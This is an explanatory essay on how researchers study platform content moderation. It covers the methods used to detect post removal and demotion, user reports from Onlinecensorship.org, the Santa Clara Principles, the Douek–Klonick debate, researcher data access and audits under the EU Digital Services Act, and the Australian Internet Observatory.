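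Other researchers have improved on checking posts only once later. In the 2025 volume by Rogers and colleagues, Lucia Bainotti logged new Pornhub videos at upload and again after an hour, a day, a week and a month. Quick removals are more likely to be automatic, so the timing helps indicate the cause. Stijn Peeters followed Telegram channels that helped people trade in illegal goods, and half of the initial set were gone three months later. Telegram displayed only a notice that a channel no longer existed, but users had been setting up backup channels and discussing them as a remedy, which suggests that Telegram had removed many of the originals.

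Repeating Gray and Suzor's study is still possible in principle. It would need 8,640 searches a day at 100 units each, or 864,000 units, while the standard daily allowance is 10,000. *Shorts vs. Regular Videos on YouTube* had an allowance of a million units a day through YouTube's research programme, so the design would fit within an approved team's allowance.

None of these checks detects demotion, where a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. This is a particular problem for studies that track a platform over time. If a platform started demoting posts that it used to delete, its removal rate would fall and it would seem more lenient, though users might lose nearly as much of their audience as before.

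Richard Rogers and Emillie de Keulenaar have suggested looking for demotion in search rankings, according to snurb.info's *Using Digital Trace Data to Study Content Moderation* (2023). A researcher would record where a video appears in the results and watch for it to drop. Another method in the 2025 volume uses research personas, accounts that researchers build up around chosen interests to see what a platform recommends.

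But search rankings are hard to interpret, because ordinary videos also fall over time. When Rieder and colleagues searched for videos about the 2024 European Parliament election just after the vote, they noted the ten with the most views. Nine still appeared in the results five weeks later, but only five appeared in later searches, although all ten were still on YouTube. A researcher tracking one of the missing five might easily have concluded that YouTube had demoted it because of its content. To support that conclusion, they would need to show that it fell faster than other videos of the same age on the same subject.

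## The case for outside auditing and access to data

The Instagram researchers could not find out whether users had deleted missing posts themselves, but the users know. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, Suzor, West and colleagues (2019) used 380 reports from people whose posts had disappeared to work out what platforms should disclose, and to whom.

### What 380 users reported

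Users sent the reports to the website Onlinecensorship.org between November 2015 and August 2017, after a platform had removed something they posted or suspended their account. Members of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and of Visualizing Impact launched the site in 2015. Two of the site's developers were among the article's four authors. Most reports concerned Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The researchers read every report, looking for problems caused by a lack of information.

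| What users reported | Reports | Share of the 380 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure what content had triggered the action | 108 | 28% |
| Confident that they understood the action | 190 | 50% |
| Offered their own theory of the platform's motives | 214 | 56% |
| Suspected political motives | 96 | 25% |
| Believed that software was involved in the decision | 50 | 13% |
| Suspected hidden restrictions, or more than the platform had admitted | 17 | 4% |

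At least 24 people who were confident they understood the decision also supplied their own theory of the platform's motives, so confidence here doesn't mean the platform had explained itself well.

The reports were self-selected, and most came from people who felt a platform had censored them unfairly. Suzor and colleagues accept that these users were a tiny fraction of everyone affected and were probably angrier than average. The reports also leave out people who wanted a post taken down and couldn't find out why it stayed up. The percentages therefore can't be applied to users in general, though the reports are still evidence of the kinds of confusion that occur.

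Facebook suspended an Australian user's page, which had many contributors, over "malicious or misleading content" and would not say which post it meant. The owner guessed that it was either a post about authoritarianism in American politics or one about a Chinese power grid, and decided that the suspension was political. With a link to the post, the owner would at least have known which one Facebook meant.

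Other users' theories contradicted each other. One blamed Facebook for hiring young people absorbed in identity politics, while another suspected male moderators who were hostile to feminists. Facebook may have made mistakes in both cases, but neither user could compare its error rates for the two sides.

Better explanations wouldn't satisfy everybody. Twitter suspended one user after a discussion of "Pizzagate", a debunked conspiracy theory about a child-abuse ring, and the user took the suspension as confirmation: "The cover-up proves conspiracy."

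### Better notices and published totals

Suzor and colleagues recommend that a moderation notice identify the post and the rule applied to it, and explain how the platform found the post and who or what made the decision. They recommend withholding the names of people who complain. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, had passed on the identities of people who reported hate speech on the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer, and those people were then harassed.

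Suzor had already helped to write a similar set of demands. Raicu, Suzor and colleagues (2018), in *Santa Clara Principles 1.0*, a joint statement by four organisations and four individuals, set minimum standards under three headings:

- **Numbers:** companies should publish, ideally every quarter, how many posts and accounts people or software flagged and how many the company removed or suspended. They should break these totals down by rule, format, source of the flag and location.
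- **Notice:** users should learn what the company removed, under which clause, how it detected the content and how to appeal.
- **Appeal:** a person who took no part in the original decision should review it, consider any new information and give reasons.

These standards would have been much more useful to the owner of the Australian page than to a researcher, because they cover totals and private notices but not records of individual decisions that outsiders could analyse. They also don't include the number of decisions reversed on appeal.

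Suppose users flag 1,000 posts as hate speech on each of two platforms, and 400 of the flagged posts on each platform break the rule. Platform A removes exactly those 400. Platform B removes 200 posts that break the rule and 200 that don't. Both companies would publish the same figures, 1,000 flagged and 400 removed, although half of Platform B's removals were wrong and it left up half of the flagged hate speech.

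*Facts and Where to Find Them*, a 2020 review by Keller and Leerssen, contains examples of misleading totals. Under a German law on illegal content, YouTube reported receiving complaints about more than 250,000 items in the second half of 2018, while Facebook reported complaints about only 1,048. Keller and Leerssen think this was probably because Facebook's complaint form was harder to find. Germany later fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting.

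Companies also can't use a low number of appeals as proof that their decisions are right, because many people apparently don't contest wrongful removals. Figures from 2013 show only eight formal objections to requests by American film companies to remove about 25 million web addresses. A separate study of copyright notices sent to Google's web search found questionable legal claims in 28 per cent of them.

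The 2018 principles had other gaps. In *Santa Clara Principles update & consultation*, a message asking advocates and scholars for comments, Suzor (2020) acknowledged that a small group had written the principles quickly and "left a lot of important voices out". In the consultation, people from about eighteen countries asked for moderators who understood local languages and cultures, more information about automation, and disclosure of governments' involvement. The 2021 revision also covers demotion, which the original did not.

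The Santa Clara Principles coalition reported in 2021 that twelve major companies had endorsed the original version of the principles, but only Reddit had fully implemented it. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter fell well short of that.

### The data that researchers would need

In the final part of their 2019 article, Suzor and colleagues ask for "fine-grained data on moderation decisions" and on how the different parts of a moderation system work. They want researchers to be able to compare platforms with one another and over time, and to investigate problems as they arise, because nobody can specify all the questions in advance. They also call for close study of the human and automated processes inside companies.

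This work would have to continue for years, well after a typical research grant had ended. The article proposes new institutions to support research around the world, with money from funding agencies and help from journalists and civil society groups in explaining the results.

The article does not list the fields a record should contain or propose safeguards for the people whose posts would be in the data. This is a serious omission, because a researcher usually has to see a post to decide whether removing it was correct, and the post might be an intimate picture shared without consent or something a teenager regrets posting. Taking the author's name off wouldn't always help, since a distinctive sentence can identify its author.

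Lumen, an archive at Harvard of legal requests to remove online material, shows that some privacy problems are manageable. It redacts the senders' personal information but otherwise lets researchers read the requests. The law professor Eugene Volokh used exact copies of court orders in the archive to discover that many people had forged orders to get pages out of Google's search results, which totals of requests could not have revealed. But Lumen holds legal requests, and much of the material they target is still online. Records of posts removed under a platform's own rules would be more sensitive, because the platform would be giving outsiders material it had decided nobody should see.

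Even good data may not change what a company does. Suzor and colleagues warn that companies can publish reports for show, to avoid stricter regulation. They also cite the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who argue that seeing into a system is not enough to hold anyone accountable for it. A researcher might prove that a platform's software treats speakers of one language badly, but a regulator, a court or enough angry customers would have to act on the finding to make the company fix it.

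### Systems or single decisions

Evelyn Douek also writes of "accountability theatre", but applies the term to the review of individual cases. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek describes moderation as "mass speech administration" and argues that regulators should focus on the choices companies make before they decide on any particular post.

For example, suppose a platform's software scores posts from 0 to 1 for hate speech and removes those above 0.9. Before an election, the company lowers the limit to 0.8, and the software removes another 50,000 posts a day. Users can appeal whether their own posts broke the rule, but no appeal would settle whether 0.8 was a sensible limit or whether the company had tested it on every language its users speak. Douek wants regulators to examine that decision, and to keep examining such decisions as the system changes.

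The legal scholar Kate Klonick published a sharp reply to Douek, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, in 2023. Douek had based the "standard picture" of moderation as a kind of court on eight works, one of them by Klonick. Klonick argues that none of the eight describes moderation so crudely, and that scholars had been writing about it as a system for two decades, citing Suzor's *Lawless* as one example.

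Klonick's more important objection is that Douek presents a false choice, because a system includes its individual decisions, and users' hard-won rights to notice and appeal can complement wider reforms. Klonick fears that dismissing those rights as theatre could help to undo them. Klonick also objects to Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation.

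For research, Klonick is right that the two approaches belong together, because auditors must judge single cases before they can calculate an error rate. But Douek is right that a better appeals process wouldn't reveal how the company chose its limit of 0.8. An auditor would need internal documents and test results as well as records of decisions. Suzor and colleagues asked for both kinds of evidence in 2019, along with better notices for users. How much power a government should have over the system is still disputed. This matters for auditing because companies have seldom handed over such evidence voluntarily.

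### What researchers can get in late 2026

API access has worsened since Gray and Suzor collected their YouTube videos. Mamaev, Angus and colleagues (2026), in *Building National Research Infrastructure for Digital Platform Observability at Scale*, report that Twitter (now X), Instagram and Facebook have restricted or withdrawn access, and that platforms have introduced charges. Reddit, Mastodon and Bluesky still make it fairly easy to collect data. Researchers can scrape web pages (copy them automatically) instead of using APIs, but many platforms forbid this in their terms and try to block it. Universities with money and programmers can cope with these changes better than others.

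Researchers can still test some AI systems without a company's records, as the Oversight Board did in its study of political satire. This method works for a chatbot that anyone can prompt, but it is much harder to use on a model that a platform runs privately to moderate posts.

#### The European database

The European Union has gone furthest in making companies disclose their decisions. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), all but the smallest platforms must give users reasons when they restrict content, and send those reasons to a public database run by the European Commission. Each record covers one decision and states the grounds for it and whether the platform used automation. Researchers can use this disaggregated data to compare platforms.

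But the database does not contain the posts, and platforms must keep personal data out of what they submit. A researcher can therefore count the posts that a platform says it removed for hate speech, but cannot check whether they were hate speech. Nor can a researcher use the database to find posts that the platform wrongly left up, because leaving a post up produces no record.

#### Access for researchers

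Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get more data. For public data, they apply directly to the platform. For data that only the platform holds, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and can then require the platform to provide it. *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains both routes. It comes from Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator in Ireland, where most of the largest platforms have their European base.

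Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they can keep the data secure and that they need all of it. These conditions supply much of the privacy protection missing from the 2019 article, but they conflict with some of its aims. Researchers have to justify their data requests in advance, whereas Suzor and colleagues wanted them to be free to follow up unexpected problems. A newspaper would not normally qualify. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of how platforms treat Australians wouldn't be enough on its own.

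In the first year, researchers seeking public data faced inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Regulators started assessing applications for non-public data only on 29 October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator. In the first half of 2026, the law firm Matheson reported that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet used its power to make a platform provide such data, but expected it to do so soon. Matheson also mentioned a report that one application had been rejected. Even after a regulator makes a request, the platform can ask for amendments, go to mediation or challenge the request in court.

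The Commission has begun to enforce the rules on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) recount in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that Republicans on a US House committee published the decision the next month and called it a "secret censorship decision".

X has since promised to screen applications faster, provide public data for free and stop using its terms to forbid scraping by eligible researchers, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although the board of national regulators had found the plan insufficient because of weaknesses in how X proposed to have the changes audited.

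Meta and TikTok face similar complaints. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that both might have made it hard for researchers to get public data, according to DW's *TikTok, Meta in breach of transparency obligations* (2025). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding, but these concern how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. They could help people like those who wrote to Onlinecensorship.org, but the announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention access for researchers.

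#### Audits under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. Auditors can see internal data that academics cannot. But they check whether the company has met its legal duties, and a company can meet a duty to give reasons for its decisions while many of those decisions are wrong. The audits therefore don't replace research into error rates. Because the company pays them, auditors also have a reason to avoid offending it, though the law requires them to be independent.

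#### The Australian Internet Observatory

Australia is trying to provide the kind of lasting institution that Suzor and colleagues called for. The Australian Internet Observatory began in 2024 with money from the national government and six universities, including Suzor's. It offers tools and training for researchers who could not build their own. The ARDC, the research data body that helps fund the observatory, hopes its long-term outcomes will include greater accountability for platforms.

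The observatory has collected more than 484 million posts from sources such as Reddit, YouTube, Bluesky and Mastodon, and keeps an archive of older Twitter data. As Mamaev and colleagues explain, users can search and analyse the collection but can't download the original posts, because that would break the platforms' terms. They can download the posts' identifiers and use them to request the posts again from the platform. This is a particular problem for studying moderation, because platforms don't normally return posts they have removed. A researcher may learn that a post is gone but not get the text needed to judge whether it broke a rule.

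The observatory also relies on data donation, in which volunteers share their own data. People can download their records from a platform, and software on their device filters out sensitive information before they send the rest to researchers. Another tool records what appears on volunteers' phones, and one version keeps only the advertisements. These methods give researchers evidence that no API provides and volunteers some control over their privacy. However, a screen recording shows only what reached the user, not what the platform withheld, and volunteers may be no more typical than the people who sent in the 380 reports.

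The observatory has funding until 2028. Mamaev and colleagues say that after that it may consider charging users to recover a small part of its costs, depending on whether it receives money for a second phase.
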